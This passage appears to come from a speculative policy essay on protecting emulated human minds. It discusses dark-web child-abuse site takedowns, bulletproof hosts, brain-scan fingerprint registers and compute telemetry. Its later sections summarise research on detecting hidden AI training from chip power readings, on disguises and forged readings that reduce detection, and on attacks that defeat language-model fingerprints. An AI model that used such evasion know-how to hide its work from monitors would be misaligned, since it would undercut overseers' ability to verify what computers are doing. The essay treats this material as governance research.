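The Playpen figures come from the US Department of Justice's *Florida Man Sentenced to Prison for Engaging in a Child Exploitation Enterprise*, the Boystown figures from EU Reporter's *4 arrested in takedown of dark web child abuse platform* (2021), and the Kidflix arrest and rescue figures from CDE Almería's *Global crackdown on Kidflix*. For the number of countries in the Kidflix case, The Hacker News gives 38 and eucrim's *Pedophile Platform “Kidflix” Shut Down* gives 35.

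Most users of these sites avoided arrest. Police arrested well under 1% of Playpen's more than 150,000 members, assuming each member had only one account. Sentences varied widely. Chase got 30 years in prison, while Son got 18 months in South Korea, as Financial Advisor's *U.S., South Korea Bust Giant Child Porn Site By Following Bitcoin Trail* reported. A court in Seoul later refused to extradite Son to the United States.

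### What a closed run would not give the police

All four sites had to let strangers in. Playpen's faulty settings revealed its server's location because the server was connected to the internet and answering requests. Faulty settings on a computer with no connection would not reveal where it is. For timing analysis, police also need someone to exchange messages with, and they can't go undercover on a machine that has only one user.

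A buyer who sells the woman's work is much more exposed, because investigators can pose as customers and his server has to stay online for long periods. According to heise online, investigators reportedly used correlations of this kind in 2017 against another German forum, Deutschland im Deep Web. The forum went offline briefly every day because the operator's home internet provider reset his connection.

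A sadist who keeps the woman to himself avoids all of this once he has the scan. Police probably have the best chance of catching him by tracing how he got it. If he bought it from a site like Welcome to Video, the seller's server may contain his account, and the bitcoin ledger will still show his payment years after he disconnected his own machine. Police who raid a seller should therefore treat the customer list as a list of places where digital persons may be suffering. They won't have this lead if he stole the scan himself, paid in cash or got it from a friend.

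Some people who could offend alone may still seek out other offenders. Hundreds of thousands of people joined a forum for abuse images to get more material and to talk to people who wouldn't condemn them. People who torment digital persons might similarly form groups to trade scans or boast about what they had done, and some would unknowingly let an undercover officer in. Nobody knows how many would have the discipline to avoid such groups.

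Finding the server would in one way achieve more for a digital person than it did for the children in these cases, because she is on the server and police who reach it have also reached her. The servers in these cases held only images of the children, who were in homes scattered across many countries. Police still had to find each child, usually by identifying a user who was abusing that child.

### Hosts that ignore complaints

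An operator who doesn't want to run his own machine can use a bulletproof host. CyberBunker, one of the best known, operated from a former NATO bunker in the German town of Traben-Trarbach. It advertised itself, so it was not hard to find. Police had more difficulty proving what its managers knew about their customers. German police raided it in September 2019 after a long investigation.

Prosecutors charged eight people with assisting about 249,000 criminal transactions, including drug sales and the distribution of child abuse images. A court in Trier convicted all eight in December 2021 and sentenced the main defendant, a 62-year-old Dutchman, to more than five years in prison, according to DW's *German court jails operators of darknet cyber hub* (2021). The judges convicted them of belonging to a criminal organization but not of assisting the individual crimes, because they could not establish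 that the defendants knew about each one. In a decision published by the criminal law journal HRRS, Germany's Federal Court of Justice largely upheld the judgment and described the group as an organization aimed at especially serious crimes.

This would be a useful precedent against a company that rented servers to people with stolen scans. Its managers would say they never looked at what their customers were running, and that might well be true. A prosecutor using the German approach would have to show that the managers built the business to serve criminals, but not that they knew about this particular woman.

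*Darknet operators of “cyber bunker” convicted and sentenced in Germany* (Dissent, 2021) reports that German prosecutors also opened 227 cases against the bunker's customers, but had to drop most of them because they could not identify the person behind the account. A raid like this could free many digital persons at once but leave most of their abusers at large, some with a spare copy of the scan.

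When many sites share one host, a single investigation can also take many of them offline. Eric Marques ran an anonymous hosting service on Tor, and the investigation into him took down more than 200 child abuse sites and hundreds of others that promoted or assisted crime, according to the US Department of Justice's *Dark Web Child Pornography Facilitator Sentenced*.

Many bulletproof hosts are in Russia or other countries that won't extradite their owners, so governments have turned to sanctions. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host that had supplied servers to criminals who used LockBit ransomware. The European Union sanctioned Stark Industries in May, and the United States sanctioned Aeza Group in July. American sanctions freeze whatever a sanctioned company owns in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with it. This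 can hurt bulletproof hosts because many of them rent data-centre space, network connections and blocks of IP addresses from ordinary companies.

Hosts can respond by changing their names. In November 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Hypercore, a British company that it said Aeza had used as a front since July to move its internet infrastructure out of reach. A web host can do this quickly because much of what it has to move is IP addresses and customer data. A company running digital persons might also need a hall full of specialized chips, and a new name wouldn't help much if suppliers could recognize the building.

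### Where the material goes next

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse images online and gets them removed, has published figures for almost thirty years on where the pages are hosted. Britain hosted 18% of the pages the charity knew about in 1996, but has hosted less than 1% since 2003. British hosting companies usually remove a page soon after the charity reports it to them, so anyone who wants to keep one online has good reason to host it in another country.

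Many went to the Netherlands, which has good internet connections and a lot of cheap hosting. The Dutch share reached 77% in 2020 and then fell to 41% in 2021, after years of criticism and growing pressure from the Dutch government. But the total number of pages the foundation confirmed rose from about 153,000 to 252,000 between those years, so the number of Dutch pages fell by only about an eighth, while the number hosted elsewhere roughly quadrupled. Some of the growth came from better searching by the foundation's analysts, so the figures don't prove that the Dutch pages moved abroad, but they give no sign that the material was disappearing. They also can't show where hidden services are, since nobody can assign a country to a server whose address is unknown.

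Takedowns of whole forums have had similarly limited effects. After closing Boystown, German police shut three more large forums with hundreds of thousands of registered users, according to DW's *Germany strikes against child sex abuse 'darknet' forums*. One was called "BoyVids 6.0", which suggests that such sites often come back under new names.

A country that enacts the three prohibitions could probably remove stolen scans from its commercial hosts, as Britain did with abuse images. That would be worth doing even if most abusers went elsewhere, because moving would cost them money and some would make mistakes. Web pages are small enough for almost any server to host, but emulations may need expensive hardware. If they do, far fewer countries will be able to host displaced runs, and most of those countries will have something to lose from a blacklist. If a human emulation can one day run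 on a desktop computer, displaced runs could move into people's homes, where charities can't send removal notices.

### Leaving a victim in place

While the FBI ran Playpen, visitors clicked on about 67,000 different links, most of which still worked, and posted 13,000 new ones. Around 26,000 of the links led to single images, most of which showed child abuse. The government had decided to let this continue because a sudden change would have warned the users. One user, Vincent Anzalone, argued that the charges against him should be dismissed because the FBI had behaved outrageously.

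Saris rejected this. She noted that agents had read every post and private message, acted when they thought a child was in immediate danger, and met regularly to decide whether to continue. They had also closed a section that encouraged members to produce new material. But she found it "troubling" that an agent posing as the administrator had told members it would soon return. By October 2016, police had identified or rescued 49 abused children through the investigation. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld her decision in 2019, though it said the strategy "falls close to the line". It accepted the FBI's reasoning that a similar site might have appeared within 24 hours if agents had just shut Playpen down.

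Another judge said that the investigation bordered on "outrageous" but still let prosecutors keep all their evidence, according to Techdirt's *Judge Says FBI's Child Porn Investigation Bordered On 'Outrageous'* (2016). The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, held in a ruling published on FindLaw that the charges would stand even if the government had acted outrageously, because the crime was serious and police had rescued children. American courts have therefore put few limits on this kind of operation.

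The argument for waiting is weaker when the victim is on the server. Each day that Playpen stayed open further harmed the children in the images, who have to live with strangers looking at them, but the images recorded abuse that had already happened. If police left a digital person with her tormentor for thirteen days to see who else logged in, the torture would continue, and at 260 times human speed it would last more than nine years for her.

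Police would also face this choice earlier than the Playpen judges did. The FBI had a copy of the site by mid-January 2015 but did not arrest Chase until 19 February, so he ran it for another month while agents prepared. In the woman's case, a similar delay would be the worst part of the operation, because the buyer would still control the server. Once police had taken it over, they could stop the harm to her while keeping the business open.

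Police might not need her to be there. Anzalone argued that the FBI could have replaced the real images with legal ones, or sent visitors to a harmless clone of the site. The FBI thought users would notice. A substitute might work better for a digital person whom customers pay to write reports or answer questions. Police could pause her and have a language model do the work in her style for two weeks. Customers who paid to torment her would be harder to fool, but an officer could type her replies, as officers already do when they pose as children online.

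Once police had the server, they could also tell her what had happened and let her decide whether to help catch the other people holding copies of her. She might well want to help, but her agreement would mean little if officers could restart her from the same saved state and try a different approach each time she refused. A court would therefore need to see a complete log of every conversation, including any she no longer remembered.

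A sensible law would forbid police to leave a digital person under an offender's control longer than it takes to prepare a safe seizure. It might allow an exception when a short delay was likely to free many others. Such cases seem to exist, since one site, Playpen, led to hundreds of rescues. But a judge should make that decision and review it every day or two, taking into account how fast the digital person is being run. In the Playpen case, the FBI decided for itself when the harm of keeping the site open had become too great.

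### Seizing a computer with someone on it

Copying a server is normally a safe way to begin an investigation, and the FBI did this with Playpen before it arrested anyone. But copying a server that holds a digital person would create a second victim. Police could wake the copy in a laboratory, but the original would still be running on the server. Police would have to pause that run too and make sure that nobody could restart the version left behind.

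Police must pause the digital person before anyone touches the power supply. Much of a running program's state exists only in the machine's working memory, which is lost when the power goes off, and the disks may be unreadable without a key held in the same memory. Police have dealt with this problem for years. When the FBI arrested Ross Ulbricht, who ran the drug market Silk Road, in a San Francisco library in 2013, agents staged an argument behind him and grabbed his laptop while it was still open. Investigators can also buy equipment that keeps a desktop computer running while they unplug it and carry it away. Neither method would work on a digital person running across several racks. Police would have to save the program's state on the spot, with engineers who understood the software. An operator who expected a raid could also set the machine to erase the digital person if he failed to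 check in, so police would need to know about this in advance.

Even a perfect seizure of a server leaves copies elsewhere untouched. Welcome to Video advertised more than a million downloads, and closing the site did not remove those files from customers' disks. Police kept quiet after seizing the server in March 2018, and the US government did not unseal its charges until October 2019. The delay gave investigators in many countries time to find customers before those customers could destroy evidence. If the files had been digital persons, the same delay would have left every downloaded copy with its captor for up to nineteen months. Announcing the raid at once could be worse, because frightened customers might delete their copies, and the most determined would disconnect their machines and carry on.

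The Kidflix investigation is a better model. Police prepared for about three years, then seized the server and made many of the arrests within two weeks in March 2025. Police in the participating countries could similarly use a list of buyers to raid as many as possible on the same morning, starting with those who had the fastest hardware. The treaty channels for sharing evidence would need to be working beforehand.

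After the raid, the woman would be both a victim and the main evidence. American law already keeps child abuse images in the custody of the government or the court, and the defence examines them at a government facility instead of receiving the usual copy. A similar rule could stop the buyer's lawyers from obtaining a copy of the woman, but it would not settle what they may look at. Her saved state might contain the best evidence of the torture, and it would also contain everything else she remembers.

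## Could an unauthorized copy of a brain scan be recognised by a fingerprint?

Police who raid a seller of stolen scans may have to find the woman's scan among thousands of huge files on his server, and an ordinary hosting company would have to find it among the millions it stores for customers. Internet companies face a similar problem with images of child abuse. They compute a short code, called a hash, from each file and compare it with the hashes of images that analysts have already identified.

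### How hash lists find known images

A cryptographic hash can identify exact copies of a file, because identical files always have the same hash and different files almost never do. The widely used SHA-256 algorithm turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing one pixel of a picture changes about half of them. Cropping the picture or saving it in another format also changes the hash, so the copy no longer matches the original.

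A perceptual hash tolerates small changes. The best-known one for images is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed in 2009 with the computer scientist Hany Farid. The software converts a picture to greyscale at a standard size, divides it into a grid and measures how the brightness changes within each square, which produces a list of 144 numbers. A resized copy gives slightly different numbers, so the software reports a match whenever two lists are close enough.

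American companies that learn of suspected abuse images on their services must report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). According to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*, NCMEC received 21.3 million reports that year, more than 99% of them from companies. Hashes work well here because about half of the reported images and nearly three-quarters of the videos were duplicates. Pictures of one child have turned up more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. NCMEC's analysts review an image at least three times before adding its hash to a shared list. By the end of 2025, NCMEC had shared 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, though companies don't have to use the list.

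A new abuse image won't match any hash on the list the companies check. In 2025, newly discovered cases made up 28% of the total that the hotline association INHOPE reported, according to HWSW's *Burjánzik az online szexuális gyermekbántalmazás*. The stolen scan would be easier to detect than these, because the clinic has the original and could have registered its hash on the day it finished the scan.

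### What makes a brain recognisable

If the thief copied the scan without changing it, a cryptographic hash would be enough to recognise it. The clinic could hash the scan in small blocks, so that a host could recognise a 100-terabyte scan after reading a few megabytes. An altered scan would need a fingerprint that still matches after changes, as PhotoDNA's does for images. It would have to be based on features of the brain that differ between people and change little as a person learns.

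Neuroscientists have looked for such features in images of living brains. They call these "brain fingerprints", after the real fingerprints that police have used for more than a century (Demuru, 2025, *Connectome brain fingerprinting*). The name caught on after a 2015 study by Emily Finn, Xilin Shen and colleagues at Yale. They used functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity, to measure how closely the activity in each pair of brain regions rose and fell together.

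*Using fingerprinting as a testbed for strategies to improve reproducibility* explains the matching procedure. Researchers scan everyone twice and make a table of these correlations from each scan. They then compare one person's first table with everyone's second tables and guess that the most similar one belongs to the same person. The Yale group studied 126 healthy young adults, and Scientific American's *"Brainprints" Pick Out an Individual from the Crowd* reported an accuracy of up to 99%. That figure used only the frontoparietal network, a set of regions involved in attention and planning. With the whole brain, the accuracy was 92–94%.

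This test is easier than the one police would face because the right person was always among the candidates. The computer only had to choose the best match and never had to detect that nobody matched. Matching also gets harder as the group grows. *Functional fingerprinting for the developing brain using deep metric learning* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the method would identify 62% of people in a group of 10,000 and 42% in a group of 100,000.

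Yeh, Vettel and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying Differences and Similarities in Whole-Brain White Matter Architecture*, tested whether a program could tell if two scans came from the same person, which is closer to what a register would need. They used diffusion MRI, which measures how water moves along nerve fibres, to describe each brain's white matter with 513,316 numbers. Using only the overall difference between two scans, the program made no mistakes in 17,398 comparisons across four groups totalling 213 people.

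Only 115 of those comparisons involved the same person twice, so the true rate of missed matches could still be about 2%. The other 17,283 paired different people. Even if they had all been independent, that many comparisons without an error could not rule out a false match rate of one in 6,000. At that rate, checking one file against a register of ten million scans would produce more than 1,600 false matches.

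White matter also changes. Researchers rescanned 24 people after one to three months and found that the similarity between a person's two scans fell by about 12.8 percentage points per 100 days. The decline evidently slows down, because at that rate a brain would become unrecognisable within two years, yet all 44 people with a second scan after a year still matched their own first scan better than anyone else's. Changes in the scanner may explain part of the decline. Identical twins were only 12.5% more alike than strangers on the same scale, so false matches between twins would be rare in a register if the same held for detailed scans.

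Newer methods are less affected by drift over time. Xu and colleagues trained a neural network on repeated scans of children to place two scans of the same child close together and scans of different children far apart. Among children it had not seen in training, it identified 97.6% when both scans came from one session and 86.6% when the scans were four years apart, although the children had grown from nine or ten years old into teenagers.

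None of these studies used anything like a scan that could run as an emulation. Yeh and colleagues mostly used MRI scans that divided the brain into cubes about 2.4 millimetres on a side. Each cube has nearly 14 times the volume of the largest piece of human brain that anyone has imaged in enough detail to see synapses. A synapse-level scan will contain far more that is unique to its owner, so telling two people apart is unlikely to be difficult. Choosing features that stay the same over time is harder, because a synapse-level scan destroys the brain and researchers can't repeat it to compare, as they can with MRI.

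### A 256-bit example

Suppose the clinic reduces each brain scan to a 256-bit fingerprint, and scans are compared by counting the bits in which their fingerprints differ. If the bits in unrelated people's fingerprints are like independent coin tosses, two such fingerprints will differ in 128 bits on average, with a standard deviation of √(256 × ½ × ½) = 8. A copy of the woman saved after she has been running for a year differs from the original scan in 20 bits, because she has learned things since. The register reports a match when two fingerprints differ in 60 bits or fewer.

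The chance that an unrelated scan falls within the threshold is the number of ways to choose up to 60 differing bits, divided by all possible patterns:

P = [C(256,0) + C(256,1) + … + C(256,60)] / 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸

The chance of a false match in any one comparison is one in 400 quadrillion, so investigators could compare a billion files with ten million registered scans and would probably see no false matches.

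Bits measured from real brains would not behave like coin tosses. All human brains have the same large structures, so some bits would have the same value in nearly everybody and would not help tell people apart. Other bits would vary together. If people with a thick bundle of fibres in one place usually have a thick one next to it, the two bits that measure them carry little more information than one. The table shows what happens if the register keeps its threshold of 60.

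| Assumption about unrelated scans | Average difference | Chance of a false match | False matches for one file among 10 million scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 256 bits are independent | 128 bits | 1 in 400 quadrillion | Practically none |
| A quarter of the bits are the same in everyone | 96 bits | 1 in 9 million | About 1 |
| Bits vary together in groups of four | 128 bits | 1 in 82,000 | About 120 |
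| Half of the bits are the same in everyone | 64 bits | 27% | About 2.7 million |

The third row is the most misleading, because the average difference is still 128 bits and a quick check would find nothing wrong. But bits that vary together in groups of four amount to only 64 independent coin tosses, so extreme results are far more common.

In *High-accuracy individual identification using a "thin slice" of the functional connectome*, Byrge and Kennedy (2019) found that as few as 40 of 64,620 connections measured by functional MRI were enough to identify people, and that even small random samples worked. This suggests that many connections carry overlapping information. Iris recognition has the same problem. John Daugman's iris code has 2,048 bits, but when he compared millions of pairs of different eyes, the codes varied as if they had only about 249 independent bits. The method still works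 very well because he measured this dependence and set the threshold to account for it.

A register of brains could do the same with a longer fingerprint, since a scan of 100 terabytes contains plenty of data. But its designers would need scans of thousands of unrelated people to find out how much their fingerprints overlap, and nobody has a complete scan of even one person. Until they had enough scans, a match should give police a reason to examine a file but should not count as proof of whose it is.

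### What would break a match

A stored scan doesn't learn, so the buyer's disk would match as well after 20 years as on the first day. A running copy changes with everything the digital person experiences. If the woman's fingerprint kept changing at the rate in the example, it would cross the 60-bit threshold after a little under four years of her own time, allowing for bits that change back. At 260 times human speed, that would take about five days. She would stay recognisable if the buyer reset her after every session. Otherwise, police might do better to look for the original scan, which he probably keeps as a spare.

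Converting the scan to another format could also defeat a fingerprint, even if the buyer wasn't trying to hide anything. Different emulation software might store the same brain in a different order or round off its numbers. *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (2026) shows that conversion can completely remove a person's identity from brain data. Ordinary correlation tables from functional MRI identified 87% of recording segments among about 950 people, but after three AI models had converted the recordings into their own internal codes, identification was no better than chance. The codes had also lost information that helps to predict people's mental abilities. A brain scan that lost so much would probably no longer run as the same person. A fingerprint based on the features that make an emulation behave like the person scanned should therefore, in principle, survive any conversion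 that leaves that person intact.

The nearest tested analogue is fingerprinting AI models. Like a brain scan, a language model is a large file of numbers that a thief can copy, train further and convert. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested whether two models had started from the same random numbers. They compared all 210 pairs among 21 public models and correctly identified every related pair, even when one model had been trained much further. Those tests failed if someone deliberately rearranged the file, so they developed another test, which compares how the models' internal parts respond to the same input. It could recognise a model after such changes and find pieces of one model inside another.

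An opponent who knows how a fingerprint works can still make it much less reliable. Nasery and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, acted as a dishonest host trying to hide the origin of a stolen model. They completely defeated ten recent fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models useful to customers. A match may not settle a dispute either. In July 2025 an anonymous group claimed that a Huawei model was derived from one of Alibaba's, citing a correlation of 0.927 between their internal patterns, but Huawei denied the claim.

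Fingerprinting may work less well on brain scans than results from AI models suggest. Separately trained language models start from different random numbers, so a close resemblance between two of them is a reason to suspect copying. Human brains all grow from nearly the same genes into the same anatomy, so a test would first have to subtract what people have in common.

Deliberate alteration would also be cruel in a way that editing a language model is not, because a buyer might have to change the woman's memories or personality to change the fingerprint. Someone who wanted to torment her in particular would have a reason not to do this, but a buyer who only wanted her labour might not care, provided she could still work. A register could therefore give some offenders a motive to damage the people they hold. Its designers could weaken that motive by basing the fingerprint on many features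 from all over the brain, so that any alteration large enough to prevent a match would also leave her unable to work.

### Who would keep the register?

A match would show that a file is the woman's scan but not that anybody had broken the law. Abuse images are illegal almost everywhere, but the clinic has a lawful copy of her scan, its backup company may have another, and the lawfully running version of her came from the same scan. The register would therefore need to list where each person had agreed to be stored or run. That list would be more valuable than the fingerprints to a thief or to a government looking for an exiled dissident.

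The fingerprints could also reveal information. Xu and colleagues found that the fingerprints in their study were related to the children's intelligence and genes. In 2021, the programmer Anish Athalye reconstructed blurry versions of the original pictures from PhotoDNA hashes, even though the hashes look like meaningless numbers.

A register could also expose people who had never been emulated. Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues (2026), in *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data*, rated 34 kinds of brain data. They judged 20 distinctive enough to single out an individual, but only one, raw structural scans that show the face, likely to reveal who that individual is. The risk is low mainly because hardly any public databases link brain data to names. A register of scans would be such a database. A thief who could convert the register's fingerprints into a form comparable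 with MRI could look for the same people in anonymous research data. Barbano, Marraffini and Wassermann (2026), in *Open-fMIND*, released processed functional MRI data from 11,379 people that anyone can download without signing an agreement.

Existing privacy law might not help. Pernet and colleagues note that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does not cover the dead, though member states may have their own rules. Scanning currently requires a dead brain, so everyone on the first register might fall outside the regulation unless lawmakers decided that a digital person has privacy rights of her own.

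Clinics could keep the register of fingerprints, since they know their patients and already hold the scans, but a clinic that had lost a scan would have an obvious motive to keep quiet. A police agency could act on matches quickly, but it could also use the register to find digital persons who had done nothing wrong. An independent body like NCMEC seems preferable, perhaps one in each country, with a court order required before it tells anyone the name behind a fingerprint. It would need only the fingerprints, not the scans. NCMEC's Take It Down service works this way for people who fear that sexual images of them as children are circulating. Their own device computes a hash of the image and sends only the hash to NCMEC. The service received more than 130,000 requests in 2025.

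NCMEC gives its hashes to companies so that they can check their own files. A brain register would do better to keep its fingerprints private and answer queries from approved hosts, because an offender with a copy of the list could keep altering a scan until it stopped matching. He could try the same thing by posing as a host, so the register would have to limit each host's queries and investigate repeated near matches. It would also need to check that whoever registered a scan had the right to do so, because a thief could otherwise register the woman's scan as his own before she did.

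Even a well-run register works only if somebody can read the file. A host can't compute the original file's fingerprint from encrypted data, and checking files on people's own devices before they encrypt them is bitterly disputed. The owner of a private server would not check files against the register at all.

### People who were never registered

The register could not be used to identify a copy of a scan that was never on it. A clinic in the lax state might not take part, and a gang that scanned a stolen brain would not report it. People scanned before the register existed would be missing unless someone with a copy added them. These unregistered people may be the victims who most need help, because nobody else knows their scans exist.

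Image companies partly rely on software that guesses whether an unfamiliar picture shows abuse to catch new material. Similar software for brains would have to judge whether a file is a scan of any human brain, and the anatomy that everyone shares would make this easier. If the law required every scan to be registered, a human brain scan that matched nothing in the register would be a reason to investigate. An honest host could then stop an unregistered scan from running without knowing whose brain it was.

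Compulsory registration could harm some of the people it was meant to protect. A digital person hiding from a violent former partner or a hostile government might have good reasons not to register, but hosts would then treat her as stolen property. The register could allow her to use a pseudonym and still require a court order to link her fingerprint to her name. She would have to trust the country's courts, and whoever guarded the database, to protect her identity even decades later.

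## Could monitoring of computers tell a running emulation from other work?

A computer running an emulation draws power, gives off heat and moves data between its chips. An outsider can measure all of these, even when nobody can check the emulation's file against a register of fingerprints. Engineers have begun using such measurements to work out what AI companies' chips are doing. Investigators looking for stolen scans could try the same, though their chances of success depend heavily on the computer's size.

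### How big a computer?

Estimates of the computing that a human emulation needs differ enormously, because nobody knows how much biological detail it has to include. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists three estimates from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, for the levels of detail their workshop participants thought most plausible. A network of simplified neurons that send each other pulses would take 10¹⁸ operations a second. Modelling each cell's electrical behaviour in detail would take 10²², and including its chemistry would raise that to 10²⁵.

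The roadmap's full range was far wider, from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰. The engineer Eric Drexler also estimated about 10¹⁵ or less, but he was comparing the brain with AI programs that do similar tasks, and a copy of one particular brain could need much more.

The table converts four of these figures into numbers of chips, assuming each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and uses one kilowatt, roughly as a current AI chip does.

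| Level of detail | Operations a second | Chips | Power | Where it could run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest model | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 1 kW | A spare room |
| Network of simplified neurons | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | 1 MW | A warehouse or part of a data centre |
| Detailed electrical behaviour | 10²² | 10 million | 10 GW | A site with the output of about ten nuclear reactors |
| Cell chemistry | 10²⁵ | 10 billion | 10 TW | Nowhere, since this is about three times the world's electricity supply |

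A sadist could easily hide one chip at home, but not 1,000, which would use as much electricity as about 800 American homes. A company could put 1,000 chips in an ordinary data centre without attracting attention. Nobody could secretly build either of the two largest machines.

A newer estimate falls between the table's second and third rows. Zanichelli and colleagues considered a moderately detailed model, which divides each neuron into five compartments and lets synapses weaken with use and then recover. They estimated that modelling a human brain this way would take a cluster close in capability to xAI's Colossus, which had 100,000 chips and was one of the largest in the world at the time. That is about 100 megawatts by the table's conversion. The model leaves out the lasting changes in synapses that store new memories, so a digital person who could keep learning would need more computing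 power.

They also describe event-driven programs, which update a synapse only when a pulse arrives. Most simulations update every neuron and synapse about 10,000 times per second of simulated time, whether or not anything has happened to it. The event-driven method could cut the computing by a factor of a hundred or more, and a hundredfold cut would reduce the cluster's power use from 100 megawatts to one.

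Running at a hundredth of human speed would cut the second row's 1,000 chips to ten, which use about as much power as a fast home charger for an electric car. The woman would still need just as much memory. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, September 2026) described a simulation of 86 billion simplified neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. The simulation needed at least 4,608 of the machine's nodes to fit in memory. Together, those nodes hold about 2.7 million gigabytes, as much as 80,000 desktop computers with 32 gigabytes each.

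Feng and colleagues also saved space by having their program discard synapses and regenerate them from a short code when needed. This worked because the synapses were random. The buyer of a stolen scan would have to store every synapse, because a real person's synapses hold her memories.

Better hardware will gradually let larger emulations run in smaller buildings. Zanichelli and colleagues found that the peak speed of computing hardware has roughly tripled every two years. If that continued, one chip could replace 1,000 in about 13 years. But memory is the main bottleneck for brain simulations, and the rate at which chips can read it has grown only 1.6-fold every two years. At that pace, the same improvement would take 29 years. Both estimates assume that each chip's power use stays constant, though faster chips have tended to use more electricity. Even so, a country that relied on the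 size of emulations to detect them might be able to do so for only a few decades.

### How workload classification works

Workload classification uses measurements such as power and memory use to infer what kind of task a computer is doing. Most of the research concerns AI. Some proposed international agreements would restrict the training of new AI models but let companies keep using finished ones, so inspectors would need to tell training from use.

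In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether readings that Nvidia's chips already provide could show when a chip is training an AI model. Their software recorded nine signals once a second: how busy the processor and its memory were, how much memory was in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data going in and out. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip. In 867 runs the chip was training an AI model, in 352 it was using a finished one, and in the other 185 it was idle or doing something else, such as physics simulations, video rendering or cryptocurrency mining.

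The software cut the readings into 30-second stretches and calculated 166 features of each, including average power and how regularly it rose and fell. It then used a vote of 400 decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions about these features, to judge whether the chip was training a model. It was right 98.2% of the time, detecting 98.90% of training and mistaking 3.06% of everything else for training.

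Training is recognisable because the chip has to work backwards through the model to correct it, which takes about twice as much computing as running the model forwards. A company can spread out or reduce this extra work, but it can't train a model without it.

When the researchers disguised the training, average detection fell to 92.2% across 20 families of disguise, each tested on a classifier that had not been trained on that family. Detection of the hardest family was 42.6%. It returned to 100% once the classifier was trained on examples of a disguise, so an inspector would detect known disguises more reliably than new ones.

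All this assumes that the readings are genuine. They reach the inspector through software, which the machine's owner can change to report false numbers or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari therefore call for chips that protect their own readings, sign them before sending them, and check that nobody has replaced the monitoring program. This risk is smaller for a cloud company monitoring its customers, because the company, not the customer, controls the machine.

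An inspector could also attach his own instrument. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia chip and took ten million readings a second for five seconds at a time. A classifier trained on 930 such recordings distinguished training, use of a finished model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models it had not been trained on. It detected at least 99% of training under three of four disguises and 48% to 88% under the fourth. An extra rule raised detection under the fourth to at least 98%. Gargiulo and Kulp credit Rahman and Tajdari with 98.2% on disguised training, but Rahman and Tajdari's own paper gives 92.2%.

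The chip's owner can't forge the probe's readings without changing what the chip does, and the four disguises slowed training by 28% to 69% on average. A slowdown like that would matter to someone who sells the woman's work, but a sadist might not mind if she ran at half speed.

The drawback is that someone has to enter the building to attach the probe. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) looks for signals that an inspector could use without trusting the computer or its chip, such as small delays when a program competes for memory. Such signals might eventually help with machines that nobody can visit.

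### What an emulation might look like

None of these studies tested a brain simulation, let alone an emulation. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would probably label a chip running the woman as not training an AI model, which would be correct but wouldn't help her. Someone would have to build a new classifier without any emulations to train it on.

The nearest substitutes for emulations are simulations like CerebroSim, which look different from AI training. Most neurons in a brain are silent at any given moment, and each neuron connects to a few thousand others scattered through the network. A computer imitating this spends most of its time fetching small pieces of data from all over its memory and does only a little arithmetic on each. At its largest, CerebroSim performed 24 quadrillion operations a second, roughly 1% of the hardware's theoretical maximum of about 2,200 quadrillion. Messages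 between its processes averaged 357 bytes, while the computer's network works best with messages of several thousand bytes.

An inspector might therefore look for a large group of chips with full memories, constant traffic in tiny messages and little arithmetic. A digital person might also run for years, while training an AI model ends after weeks or months. Her memory use would hardly change, since she has the same brain from one day to the next.

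Because of this low efficiency, the table may also understate the number of chips needed. If an emulation could use only 1% of each chip's capacity, a run that needed 10¹⁸ operations a second would take 100,000 chips instead of 1,000 and would be much harder to hide. Engineers would try to design chips better suited to emulation, and a classifier trained on today's hardware might not work on them. LineShine already differs from the machines in Rahman and Tajdari's study, which covered only groups of up to eight Nvidia graphics chips.

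Ordinary neuroscience simulations would show the same signs as an emulation. Feng and colleagues built their simulation to study epilepsy. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) describes software for simulating networks like those of the human cortex, also for research. Programs that trace fraud through millions of bank accounts access scattered locations in memory in a similar way. A lawful emulation would also look exactly like an unlawful one. The clinic's run of the woman and the buyer's run started from the same scan and might use the same software, and her consent to one of them does not change its electricity use.

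Pain would be just as hard to detect. A program that updates every synapse at every step does the same amount of work whether the emulated person is asleep or in pain. An event-driven program would use more power when more of her neurons were firing, but fear or dancing could also cause that. Feng and colleagues compared epileptic and healthy activity by plotting when individual neurons fired, which an inspector with only a power meter could not do.

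Repeated resets might be easier to notice. If the buyer reset the woman after every session, the computer would reload the same enormous file each time, and a hosting company's storage logs would record it. Researchers also restart simulations from a saved point, so the pattern would justify questioning the customer but would not prove abuse.

### One hundred emulations among a million jobs

Even an accurate classifier gives mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose a country's data centres are running a million jobs, 100 of them emulations, and a new classifier recognises emulations as well as Rahman and Tajdari's recognises training.

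- Emulations it finds: 100 × 98.90% ≈ 99
- Other jobs it flags by mistake: 999,900 × 3.06% ≈ 30,600

About one flagged job in 310 would be an emulation. If 95 of the 100 emulations were running with consent, investigators would have to check about 6,200 flagged jobs for each victim they found. At one working day per job, checking all 31,000 or so would take 140 people one year.

The table shows what would help.

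| Jobs checked | Emulations among them | False-positive rate | Emulations found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 3.06% | 99 | 30,600 |
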